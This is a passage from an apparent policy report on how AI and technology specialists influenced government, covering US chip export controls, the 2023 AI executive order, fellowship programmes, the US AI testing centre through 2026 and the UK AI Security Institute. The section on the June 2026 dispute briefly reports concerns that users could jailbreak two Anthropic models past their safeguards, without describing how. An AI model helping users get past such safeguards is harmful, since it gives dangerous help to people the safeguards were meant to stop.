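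| Repairs and other help | Stop companies from repairing equipment in China | Stopped Americans from supporting chip production at certain Chinese plants |
| AI chips | Refuse them for particular uses and to particular users | Restricted them for China as a whole |
| Allies | Act together with Japan and the Netherlands | Acted alone, then won both over in January 2023 |

The 2022 rule closely matches the papers on equipment. Khan made the suggestion about repairs in a discussion that Export Compliance Daily (2020) reported in July. The rule's limits on chips themselves went much further than the papers. Khan and Flynn had wanted democracies to keep control of advanced chips so that they could refuse them for dangerous uses, and Flynn said in the same discussion that very narrow controls could exclude the Chinese government while still allowing civilian use. Under the rule, even a Chinese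 company that wanted the best chips for a shopping website would normally be refused.

The papers can't explain the most striking part of the rule, its wider ban. The researchers may have changed their minds after they took office, as AI systems improved and it became harder to tell civilian from military buyers. Someone else in government may also have pushed for the ban. A scorer who gave one point for any recommendation about chips would miss the difference between the papers and the rule, and would overstate the researchers' influence.

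### Whether the controls would have come anyway

Both parties already wanted to restrict China's access to technology. In 2019 the first Trump administration stopped American firms from supplying Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, without a licence. Suppliers got round this by shipping from outside the United States, so in 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. It also restricted sales to China's leading chipmaker and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China its best chipmaking machines. McGuire says Trump's officials had shown these measures would work.

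Biden's team inherited some of the staff as well as the tools. Thomas Krueger joined the NSC in 2020 to work on export controls and stayed until 2022. His Just Security biography, *Thomas Krueger*, lists policy on AI and chipmaking equipment among his accomplishments. The CSET group already had instructions during Biden's transition to begin work on equipment controls. That looks like the selection problem described earlier.

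They also had a powerful sponsor in Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, whom *New Semiconductor Export Controls Coming Into Focus* (Ambrose, 2022) calls an architect of the controls. In September 2022 Sullivan announced that staying a couple of generations ahead of China in chips was no longer enough, and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible. On Hall's scale, this announcement by a politician's closest adviser changed the goal of policy as well as the instrument.

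The design of the rule is harder to explain without the specialists. Trump's measures had mostly targeted one company at a time. The new ones set limits for a whole country, and Swanson (2022), in *Biden Administration Clamps Down on China's Access to Chip Technology*, reported that experts saw them as more comprehensive than Trump's aggressive but scattershot approach. A tougher list of banned companies would also have satisfied members of Congress who wanted action. When officials revised the rule in 2023, the Commerce Department proposed letting Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sell China something close to a chip it had designed to stay within the 2022 limits. The White House and the other departments refused. Officials with different priorities might well have adopted that weaker version.

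Much of this account comes from people who worked on the controls and have reason to see their own role as important. But Dean Ball, who later served under Trump and has no such reason, says he also heard that White House staff had heavily influenced the chip rules. The specialists probably had more influence on how the government restricted AI chips, and perhaps on how soon, than on whether it would restrict China at all.

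### How the controls fared after 2022

The specialists had to keep revising their work. Nvidia responded to the first rule by designing weaker chips for China, and the government banned those a year later. In December 2024 it restricted advanced memory chips, and in the Biden administration's last days it issued the "AI diffusion" rule, a worldwide system for controlling sales of AI chips. Thea Kendler, who helped run the controls at Commerce, said officials had done their best with the information they had, but that information kept changing. British monetarists had similar trouble when banks and savers reacted to the money supply target.

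Trump's second administration withdrew the diffusion rule in May 2025. That summer it reversed its own ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, in return for 15% of the proceeds. It also used controls on chip design software to bargain with China, imposing them in May and lifting them in July after China agreed to resume some rare earth exports. Most of the earlier restrictions stayed in place, but their purpose had partly changed from protecting a technological lead to winning trade concessions.

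The staff had changed even more. The administration closed the NSC directorate that had designed the controls, and the Commerce bureau responsible for them lost at least 30% of its staff for export control policy and licences. One former official, speaking to The Wire China, compared the situation to trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists.

By mid-2026 the president and Congress were moving in opposite directions on chip export controls. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) describes a "tech détente" in which Washington relaxed its controls, partly out of fear that China would withhold rare earths. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills (Wired-Gov, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026). Another bill, the MATCH Act, would tighten controls on more of the chip industry.

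This split weakens the strongest form of the rival explanation. Congress was still hostile to China in 2025 and 2026, but a president with other priorities loosened the controls anyway. However, Biden, Sullivan and their remaining advisers were all replaced when the presidency changed hands, so we can't tell from the reversal which of them had mattered most.

Whether the controls were a good idea is a separate dispute. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares them with CoCom, the Western system that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. CoCom's list kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect, and the Soviet Union still got key technologies. The American controls also grew every year from 2022 to early 2025. The Internet Governance Project's *Running a Race Looking Backwards* (2026) argues that they strengthen China's determination to build its own chip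 industry. Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce bureau under Biden, replies in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that China still cannot make comparable chips and has to combine weaker ones at greater cost. He is defending his own record, but he and the critics could both be right, since controls could slow China now and make it more self-sufficient later.

### The executive order of October 2023

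Biden's executive order on AI dealt more directly with safety. It required developers of powerful general-purpose models to report their training and safety tests to the government, and required the federal standards agency to develop safety standards. By then Matheny had left the White House to run the RAND Corporation. In December 2023 Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for the section containing the reporting requirement.

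Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the committee that oversees science and technology, pursued the matter in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He noted that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to Congress on 19 September 2023. Biden signed the order less than six weeks later, on 30 October, so much of the text had probably been drafted by the time Alstott testified. If RAND had been working with the White House, Alstott may have recommended measures he already knew were in the draft. Comparing the order with advice from a year earlier would be a better test of RAND's influence.

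RAND's spokesman described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Matheny seemed to claim more in an internal meeting that October. According to the Washington Examiner, he said RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an order the White House was about to issue. Both accounts could be true, because an initial recommendation can be a paragraph of draft law. But they don't show how much of that draft survived.

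Cruz's letter is a partisan source. He calls the order a plan to control speech and wrongly describes Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of AI companies. But he has a point about RAND's access. Its staff held no government posts and answered to no minister or voter, and in 2023 Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million for what Cruz calls its "work on potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Matheny was also one of five trustees who oversee Anthropic, a leading AI company the order would affect. None of this shows that a funder or company chose any clause of the order.

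The order lasted less than 15 months. Trump revoked it in January 2025, although the testing centre in the Commerce Department remained. A RAND paper had warned in April 2024 that a new president could overturn the order, and suggested that Congress consider something more permanent. The chip controls were also executive action that Trump could have undone, but he kept most of them. This is most likely because many Republicans wanted those controls, while much of the party and many people in Silicon Valley disliked the safety order. AI safety researchers who depend on one party's president can therefore expect to lose some of their work when that president leaves.

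### Writing Trump's AI Action Plan

Dean Ball's case shows what a specialist can do for a president with different aims. Ball advised on AI at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2025. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, he explains that the office has no budget to hand out and cannot give departments orders. It had 25 or 30 staff, compared with the 150 he had heard it employed under Biden. But the president had assigned it to write the AI Action Plan, and Ball was in charge of the draft for most of that time. When departments sent conflicting comments, he decided which to accept.

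Ball also arranged the process to limit the number of people who could interfere. Until the last minute, each department saw only the recommendations that concerned it. He compares this to running between 20 and 40 small consultations in parallel. He used AI to predict departments' objections before he heard them, and visited officials in person to explain what he wanted. The text was about three-quarters finished by late April, and he spent the next two and a half months mainly on getting departments to agree.

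Ball did most of his research before he took the job. He found the White House a poor place to develop ideas, because nobody had time, and concluded that people have to arrive with their ideas "fully baked". This supports the case for preparing a programme in advance and is consistent with Friedman's view. It also suggests that a fellow who plans to spend the first six months in government working out what to propose is probably starting too late.

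Trump set the goal, which Ball summarises as American dominance in AI. Ball could choose among many ways to pursue it, and the plan made more than 90 recommendations. Some overlap with what safety researchers want, such as more secure data centres and better intelligence on the capabilities of Chinese AI developers. Ball thinks Republicans are receptive to worries about keeping AI under human control. But the White House had selected people who would serve its aims. Its personnel office asks candidates to predict the president's position on an issue and justify the prediction. A specialist who wanted to slow AI development would have found it hard to give a satisfactory answer honestly.

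The plan made recommendations that departments had no legal duty to follow. Five cabinet secretaries joined the president and vice president to launch it, and departments then began to cite it in support of their own projects. That is encouraging, although a department may cite a popular plan to justify something it already intended to do. Ball left in August 2025, soon after the plan was published. He thought the next stage needed people who knew how the departments worked, and that understanding AI systems in detail would not help him get an intelligence agency to act.

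The table applies the six conditions to the three cases. Only the first case involves an insider cohort as defined here, because RAND's staff were outsiders and Ball was a single adviser.

| Condition | Chip controls, 2021–22 | Executive order, 2023 | AI Action Plan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared doctrine | Mostly met: agreed on equipment, less clear on chips | Unclear | Does not apply: one main author |
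| Prepared programme | Met: published proposals | Partly met: RAND's drafts | Met: research done beforehand |
| Posts with authority | Met: the NSC | Partly met: White House staff, but not RAND's | Partly met: held the pen, could not give orders |
| Political sponsor | Met: Sullivan and Biden | Met: Biden | Met: Trump and his cabinet |
| Opening | Met: a new government, then tension over Taiwan | Met: public alarm about AI | Met: a new president who wanted to replace Biden's order |
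| Staying power | Partly met: most rules survived, the team did not | Not met: revoked | Too early to judge: the author left |
| What followed | New instruments and a wider goal | A reporting duty, soon removed | Recommendations with no legal force |

### Fellows from Horizon and TechCongress

Appointments like these are open to few people and depend on who wins the election. Fellowships are easier for a funder to arrange. The Horizon Institute for Public Service came from the same circle of people as the chip controls. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot helped launch CSET, and Matheny has sat on its board. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot recalls that he met engineers who wanted to work on policy but had no experience of it, and that he had few programmes to send them to.

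Horizon's applicants answer written questions, give interviews and references, and do a short paid work test. Those it selects train part-time for about ten weeks, learning how government works and how to write memos. They then approach offices they would like to join, and each office decides whether to take them. The office directs their work while Horizon pays them. Most placements last a year, and fellows can often renew them once. According to Binghamton University, the 2027 programme offers:

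- $78,000 for junior fellows, who can work only at think tanks
- $130,000 for fellows
- at least $190,000 for a new grade of senior fellows, who will lead projects and advise senior officials

In 2023 most fellows received $105,000, so the standard salary has risen by about 24%. Zwetsloot said then that Horizon did not want to pay so much that it attracted people who would later refuse a government salary. The senior grade may conflict with that policy, but it also addresses a weakness of the program, since a recent graduate on a one-year placement will rarely be the person drafting policy.

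Horizon has more than 100 current and former fellows, and they don't all work on AI. One helped run the health department's programme of free Covid tests and masks. Fellows of TechCongress, an older scheme that places technologists only in Congress, do equally varied work. *Where They're Serving* lists 15 people in TechCongress' 16th class, in 2026. Eight work for Democratic members or committee staff, six for Republicans, and one for the House Appropriations Committee. AI appears in nine of the 15 job descriptions, usually alongside subjects such as privacy or energy, and none mentions catastrophic risk. Counting all these fellows as AI safety researchers would greatly exaggerate how many such researchers work in government.

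### What placement figures leave out

Both programmes can say where their fellows went, but this doesn't show what any office did differently. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, by the donor adviser Founders Pledge, is the closest to an outside evaluation. It draws on interviews with several fellows and people who knew Washington policy. At that time Horizon had placed more than 50 people, and everyone who had finished was still in policy or public service. All the fellows interviewed said the programme had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service, but Founders Pledge thought it too early to judge the effect on careers. The report did not measure effects on policy, and no independent evaluation seems to have done so since.

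Even the retention figures need to be compared with what would have happened without the fellowship. Suppose 90 of 100 fellows stay in policy work, but 60 of them would have found such a job anyway. The programme would then have added 30 people, or fewer if some of them took posts that equally good candidates would have filled. Horizon could roughly estimate its effect by tracking applicants who narrowly missed selection. If most of them also ended up in government, the fellowship would matter less than its retention figures suggest.

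The policy effects are harder to trace. In August 2025, for example, the Republican senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would make chip companies offer their best products to American customers before foreign ones. Senators added the bill to their version of the annual defence act. Banks's office did not answer the Washington Examiner when it asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill, so the fellow's contribution, if any, is unclear. The study of congressional aides also gives reason to suspect that Banks wanted a fellow because he already planned to work on chips.

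### Whether foundation money buys influence

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises its findings. Three senators were helping the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows. Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed licensing for AI, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. The arrangement was legal because a 1970 act lets nonprofits pay people to work in federal offices.

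Critics quoted by Politico feared that the fellows would direct attention to the long-term dangers of AI and away from rules on present harms that would restrict companies sooner. Two years later, the Examiner complained that the fellows served effective altruists who favour chip controls. One Horizon fellow had worked on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, in Horizon's words, "supporting export controls", and another had studied them at the Commerce bureau. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says fellows have a conflict of interest when they work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

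These accusations are not very consistent with each other. Chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales, and a licensing law would restrict OpenAI, though either measure might hurt the company's rivals more. A foundation with strong beliefs about AI is also different from a company protecting its profits. But the definition of capture used here covers anyone who funds officials' salaries, including people with good intentions. The grants are large enough to take seriously. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon about $2.9 million to start, and Good Ventures, another of Moskovitz's organisations, gave it $11.8 million in 2023.

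Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and does not screen fellows for their beliefs. It has other funders, and it refuses money from donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Someone close to the institute told the newspaper that some fellows are sceptical of export controls and effective altruism, and a few have published criticism of apocalyptic claims about AI.

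Horizon's strongest defence is that host offices are independent and can reject a fellow or ignore their advice. Its rule on donors is weaker protection, because the programme Open Philanthropy paid for could attract people who already shared its concerns without anyone being told what to write. Party balance doesn't settle the matter either, since the economics course for federal judges took appointees of both parties and still seems to have moved their decisions in one direction. A better test would be to ask fellows about their policy views when they apply, compare their answers with those of other technologists, and ask the fellows again when they leave.

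If Horizon's fellows disagree about AI and each works on whatever the office wants, as Horizon says in its defence, they are also less likely to shift policy as a group. They would lack the shared doctrine that the Chicago economists had, and that the CSET group had on chipmaking equipment. They may still help a senator understand a bill or notice that a company's claim is false. A funder who wants them to promote a common agenda would have to make the fellowship more like the one its critics describe.

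Zwetsloot himself does not see fellowships as a lasting solution, because government needs permanent staff with this expertise. Public salaries would remove the objection to foundation money, but they would also make the specialists' jobs depend on the next administration, as happened with the NSC's technology staff in 2025.

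## The US government's AI testing centre, 2023 to 2026

The testing centre in the Commerce Department survived the change of president in 2025 better than the NSC's technology staff did, because the Trump administration kept it and, at first, most of its people. It is also the closest thing in Washington to a group of AI safety researchers inside government. But by November 2026 it had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its results.

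### Testing by agreement

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after Biden signed his executive order on AI. Its main job was to test new models before release, which the White House had persuaded leading developers to allow earlier that year. The tests were mostly for dangers to national security, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

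Elizabeth Kelly came from the White House in February 2024 to be the institute's first director. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Rob Reich, who was on loan from Stanford, recalls that he was about the fifth person to join. He started that April, on the same day as Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who took charge of designing the tests. By the summer there were 20 to 25 staff. They worked closely together, but their training varied. Reich is a political philosopher and says he has no technical background.

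The institute could not make rules. It signed detailed agreements with individual companies about access to their models and who would see the test results, and it was supposed to inform the officials who did make rules. Reich thinks the companies agreed readily because they could then say that someone outside the company had tested their models, which might also help them in court after an accident. He worried that people would mistake a few narrow tests for a safety certificate.

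When Reich left in January 2025, no company had withdrawn. He hoped that the focus on national security would protect the institute, since a Republican president had as much reason as a Democrat to worry about biological weapons. He seems to have been right about its survival. In June 2025 the administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to support American innovation as well as test for security risks. The institute had never had the power to limit anybody, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said at the time that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

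### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the centre. He started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's sources said officials objected to his time at Anthropic, which was then in a bitter dispute with the administration, and that some senior White House figures had not known about the appointment. The Commerce Department told Mitchell only that it had decided to move in a different direction.

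An official who tests a former employer's products has a conflict of interest, and a government worried about industry capture might reasonably refuse to hire one. But Dean Ball, who had drafted Trump's AI Action Plan, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. The objection also seems to have been to Anthropic in particular. If so, recruitment will be harder, because other researchers considering a government post will have noticed what happened to Burns, and much of the relevant experience is inside a handful of companies, any of which may fall out with the White House.

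His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?* describes a neuroscientist with a long career in government research, including seven years at the Office of Naval Research. He therefore knew how agencies worked, and the White House had no reason to distrust him. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports a Commerce official's claim that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. That is possible, but the department didn't say so when it announced him. Arvind Raman became acting director, three weeks after being sworn in as head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks. It still hadn't done so by 8 November, according to the Associated Press'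 *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

### Ten million dollars

The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This seems inconsistent with Reich's recollection that the centre relied on leftover money, unless he meant that the Commerce Department had to find the $10 million within its existing budget. The centre's British counterpart gets about eight times as much. If a specialist cost $300,000 a year with overheads, a staff of 25 would use $7.5 million of the centre's budget, leaving $2.5 million for computing power and everything else.

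Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, sponsored a bill, H.R. 9363, to establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously in June 2026. Obernolte also proposed raising the figure to $100 million, which he thinks is closer to what the work will need, but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what the right amount was. The committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have voted for the increase. A statute would make the centre harder to close, as one did for the Council of Economic Advisers, but an administration could still leave the director's post empty or ignore the centre's results.

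Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the committee in July that the centre could use more money. He wants it to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", since private employers pay so much more. That would probably attract better applicants, but staff would leave sooner. If the average tour lasted two years, a team of 25 would have to replace 12 or 13 people every year, and each newcomer would need time to learn the tests and get to know the companies.

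### The June dispute over Anthropic's models

The best test of the centre's influence came in June 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It directed agencies to set up a framework in which developers could give the government access to a frontier model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order expressly ruled out compulsory licensing or clearance (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

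This was close to the arrangement the centre had been running since 2024, and it came from a president who had revoked Biden's order. I would be cautious about crediting the centre's staff without knowing who drafted the new order. The White House and the companies had agreed on voluntary access before the centre existed, and officials alarmed by the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model might have wanted early access whatever the centre did. If the staff's work did lead to the order, it could be their greatest success, because they had kept the arrangement going until a hostile administration found that it needed it.

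Nine days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy was worried that users could jailbreak Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable, by getting round the safeguards that stop the models from giving dangerous help. The following night the government imposed export controls on both models, and Anthropic took them offline. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) relies mainly on unnamed officials who were angry with the company. Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

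It isn't clear which agency gave that approval. If the centre had tested Fable and found it acceptable, one phone call from an executive outweighed its findings within a day or so. If it hadn't tested the model, somebody approved the year's most closely watched model without asking the government's own testers. Either way, the centre doesn't seem to have had much influence. Anthropic's complaint also resembles the misunderstanding Reich had feared, in which a company treats access and testing as permission.

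Haas would have expected officials this uncertain to turn to their experts. The administration lacked technical knowledge elsewhere, because its two main AI advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, were technology investors and were leaving or had stepped back. But it was a company's warning that led the government to act. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) names Lutnick, Bessent, the White House chief of staff and an economic adviser as the people in charge that month. It describes Fall as the official holding technical meetings in Washington while Lutnick negotiated at the G7 summit.

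The centre's staff probably mattered most in those meetings. *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026) reports that the centre's researchers joined working groups with Anthropic at the Commerce Department, alongside staff of the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Financial Express, citing Politico, reports that Fall led talks with senior Anthropic executives on how to restore access. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Lutnick said that the company had dealt with the government's concerns. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Anthropic still insisted that its models had been safe all along.

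Someone had to judge whether the new safeguards were good enough, and the centre's researchers were the obvious choice. The published accounts don't show whether a test result settled the matter or the two sides simply made a deal. If a test result did settle it, the researchers' role fits Kingdon's finding that specialists shape the policy alternatives after politicians have chosen the subject.

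The dispute also showed that the Commerce secretary had the legal power to stop a release and the testers in his department did not. The June order had disclaimed any licensing of models, but ten days later he used export law to create what Axios calls, in effect, a licensing regime.

### The centre's part in the decisions of 2026

The centre was less visible in other federal decisions. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV noted that the list of participants included the Commerce Department but not the centre, although assessing cybersecurity risks is part of the centre's job. Its staff may have contributed through the department. Even so, the omission suggests that senior officials may not have valued the work of the government's specialists on AI and cyberattacks.

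The centre had another chance to influence policy when officials argued about whether to restrict Chinese models. It had already published assessments of two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* describes proposals to put Chinese developers on a trade blacklist, or to make American companies that host their models liable for security breaches. Officials who feared harm to innovation defeated these proposals. The argument began again in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that beat the best American ones on some tasks. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either side relied on the centre's assessments.

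| Federal decision, 2026 | Known part played by the centre |
|---|---|
| February: the Pentagon blacklists Anthropic for refusing to loosen limits on military use | None known; the dispute was about terms of use |
| 2 June: order on voluntary testing before release | Helps to carry it out; part in drafting unknown |
| 12 June: export controls on Anthropic's models | None known in the decision to impose them |
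| 30 June: controls lifted | Took part in the technical talks; weight of its findings unknown |
| July: Gold Eagle | Not a named participant |
| To July: no new restrictions on Chinese models | Had published two assessments; no known effect |
| September: voluntary safety accord with AI companies | None known |
| 16 November: rule on renting restricted chips through overseas data centres | None known |

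The centre's staff clearly took part in one decision on this list and have a role in carrying out another. The list may understate their contribution because it counts only federal decisions. It leaves out cases where a tester finds a flaw and persuades the company to fix it before release, and the agreements keep much of this work confidential. The staff may have done more good this way than in any meeting at the Commerce Department, but outsiders cannot check.

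In 2026 the centre stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, which made its work harder to check. In August, members of Congress began to ask why it had stopped. Publication matters more to the centre than it would to a regulator, because a regulator can act on a secret finding, while the centre's findings have an effect only if someone with power reads them. Publishing them was its only way to reach readers outside the government.

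The centre's methods may also be falling behind the systems it tests. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who co-wrote a paper on testing AI agents, told the Associated Press that evaluators used to look only at the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. An agent can do that and still make a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to examine every step, but there is still no standard procedure for doing so.

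### Closer to the White House

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. RadarOnline's tabloid account, *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026), lists the force's other members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office. Trump had also ordered agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and that autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

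Eight days after the announcement, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had apparently invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier, around the time of the Burns affair. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. All of this comes from unnamed sources, and the two reports may describe the same arrangement.

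Critics fear that the White House could now alter or bury findings that the AI industry dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, adds that Clayton's appointment turns AI safety into a national security matter, where officials decide in secret and give less weight to privacy and consumer protection. Reich had argued for a public scientific body partly insulated from party politics, and gave the Federal Reserve as an example. But the Federal Reserve's independence rests on a statute, and the centre had none when he worked there.

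The timing of the halt in publication makes it ambiguous evidence for the critics. Congress was asking about the halt two months before the reported move, but by then Kratsios and Cairncross had begun to help manage the centre. They may have stopped the reports. It is also possible that the centre had too few people to finish them, or that nobody wanted to approve a controversial report while the director's job was vacant.

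The other view is that a testing centre's independence is worth little if nobody consults it. A White House official said problems working with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions are made. Others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money. The chip controls give this view some support, since the specialists behind them worked at the NSC and not in a single department.

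Those specialists, though, worked for a national security adviser who wanted what they proposed. It is less clear that Kratsios and Cairncross can offer the same backing. Kratsios's office cannot give departments orders, as Ball found when he worked there. In June, Axios reported a deepening clash between Cairncross and Bessent, whose allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. The new Force under Clayton may matter more than either Kratsios or Cairncross. The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which National Law Review describes as the department's main point of contact with Clayton's group. The centre's reported link to the White House, by contrast, is informal and runs through other people.

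Both views could be right, because the three officials might be listened to while the centre they left gets weaker. Losing three senior people is serious for such a small staff. We would learn most from a case in which the centre found a grave fault in a model the White House wanted released. If the release went ahead on schedule and the finding stayed secret, the critics would have been right to worry.

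### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Future committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration's links with industry. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system causes harm.

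The centre could gain from this, particularly if Lofgren takes over the science committee. But its main sponsor, the Republican Obernolte, will be in the minority. He also co-wrote a broader AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, with the Democrat Lori Trahan, who may now rewrite and advance it without him. If Congress doesn't pass H.R. 9363 before the session ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

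More interest in testing will not necessarily mean more work for the centre. A bill introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, to review models before release. The Commerce Department would write the regulations. The NSA would have 30 days to review each model, with a possible extension of another 30, and the company would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model. If the government missed the deadline, the company could go ahead, so a shortage of testers would mean that models reached the public unexamined.

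In November, New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched a state testing programme at Binghamton University without waiting for Congress, with contributions from more than 80 scientists. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* notes that the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly. Companies do let the federal centre's staff see unreleased models, but the public no longer sees what the staff find.

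A federal law that gave testers both access and authority would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if every member votes, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate for an override.

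## AI specialists in the British government and the European Commission

A British government with a majority in Parliament can pass a law without the two-thirds vote needed to override Trump's veto. Britain still has no law on frontier AI, although it employs more specialists in the subject than Washington's testing centre does. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* (2026), a job advertisement published that summer by the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes the institute as the world's largest and best-funded team working on the risks of advanced AI. By contrast, EU law gave the European Commission powers over AI companies before the Commission had many people who could judge their models.

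### A taskforce that answered to the prime minister

The institute began in 2023 with a few people around Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. Henry de Zoete, an entrepreneur and former ministerial aide, advised him on AI. In June Sunak appointed the investor Ian Hogarth to chair a new Foundation Model Taskforce. Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times in April calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI", so Sunak knew roughly what advice he would get. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, helped prepare the Bletchley summit that November.

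Few groups of experts start with as much money and as few people above them as the UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce. According to the government's announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, Hogarth reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and had an initial £100 million. The government modelled the taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, and gave it the same delegated authority.

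The purpose of the money changed quickly. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the £100 million was originally for a taskforce to help the country adopt the next generation of safe AI. Twelve weeks after Hogarth's appointment, they renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to acknowledge its work evaluating risks from the most advanced systems. This change in focus could be the cohort's earliest success, but Sunak had already announced a safety summit when he picked Hogarth, and he may have wanted the taskforce to concentrate on risk from the start.

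In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called itself a "start-up inside government" and argued that a neutral third party had to test models because companies would otherwise be assessing their own. It needed researchers to do this, but Hogarth recalled in the AI Security Institute's fourth progress report that the science and technology department had one AI researcher when he arrived. Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive* reports that the taskforce considered persuading leading researchers to join the government its hardest problem, partly because of pay and partly because companies offered more prestige and more to learn.

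The institute hired technical staff quickly. According to Hogarth (2023), its research team had tripled by the end of October 2023 and had a combined 150 years of experience in frontier AI research. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical researchers. The department's annual report, DSIT (2026), lists over 100 technical staff at the institute.

### Hiring around the usual rules

British law normally requires civil service jobs to go to the best candidate in an open competition, which can take months, whereas a new hire at an AI company can start about a week after applying. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains how the institute avoided this delay. In 2024 the commission, which enforces the rules, began giving the institute "class approvals" to hire a small number of people without an open competition,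 if the roles fell within agreed limits and candidates passed several technical and behavioural interviews. After monitoring the results, the commission raised the institute's allowance, and it has since extended the method to other public bodies.

These exceptions are for fixed periods. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing whom the institute appointed for 24 months. Such contracts bring people in quickly, but after two years the institute must persuade them to stay or find others. DSIT's *Response* to questions about its appointments confirms that many of the department's exceptions were for the institute's technical staff.

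The approvals cover recruitment but not pay. The AI Security Institute can pay scientists more than their managers. In 2026 it advertised a salary of £230,000 to £240,000 for a research chief (*Chief Research Officer*) and £100,000 to £162,500 for the person in charge (*Director AISI*).

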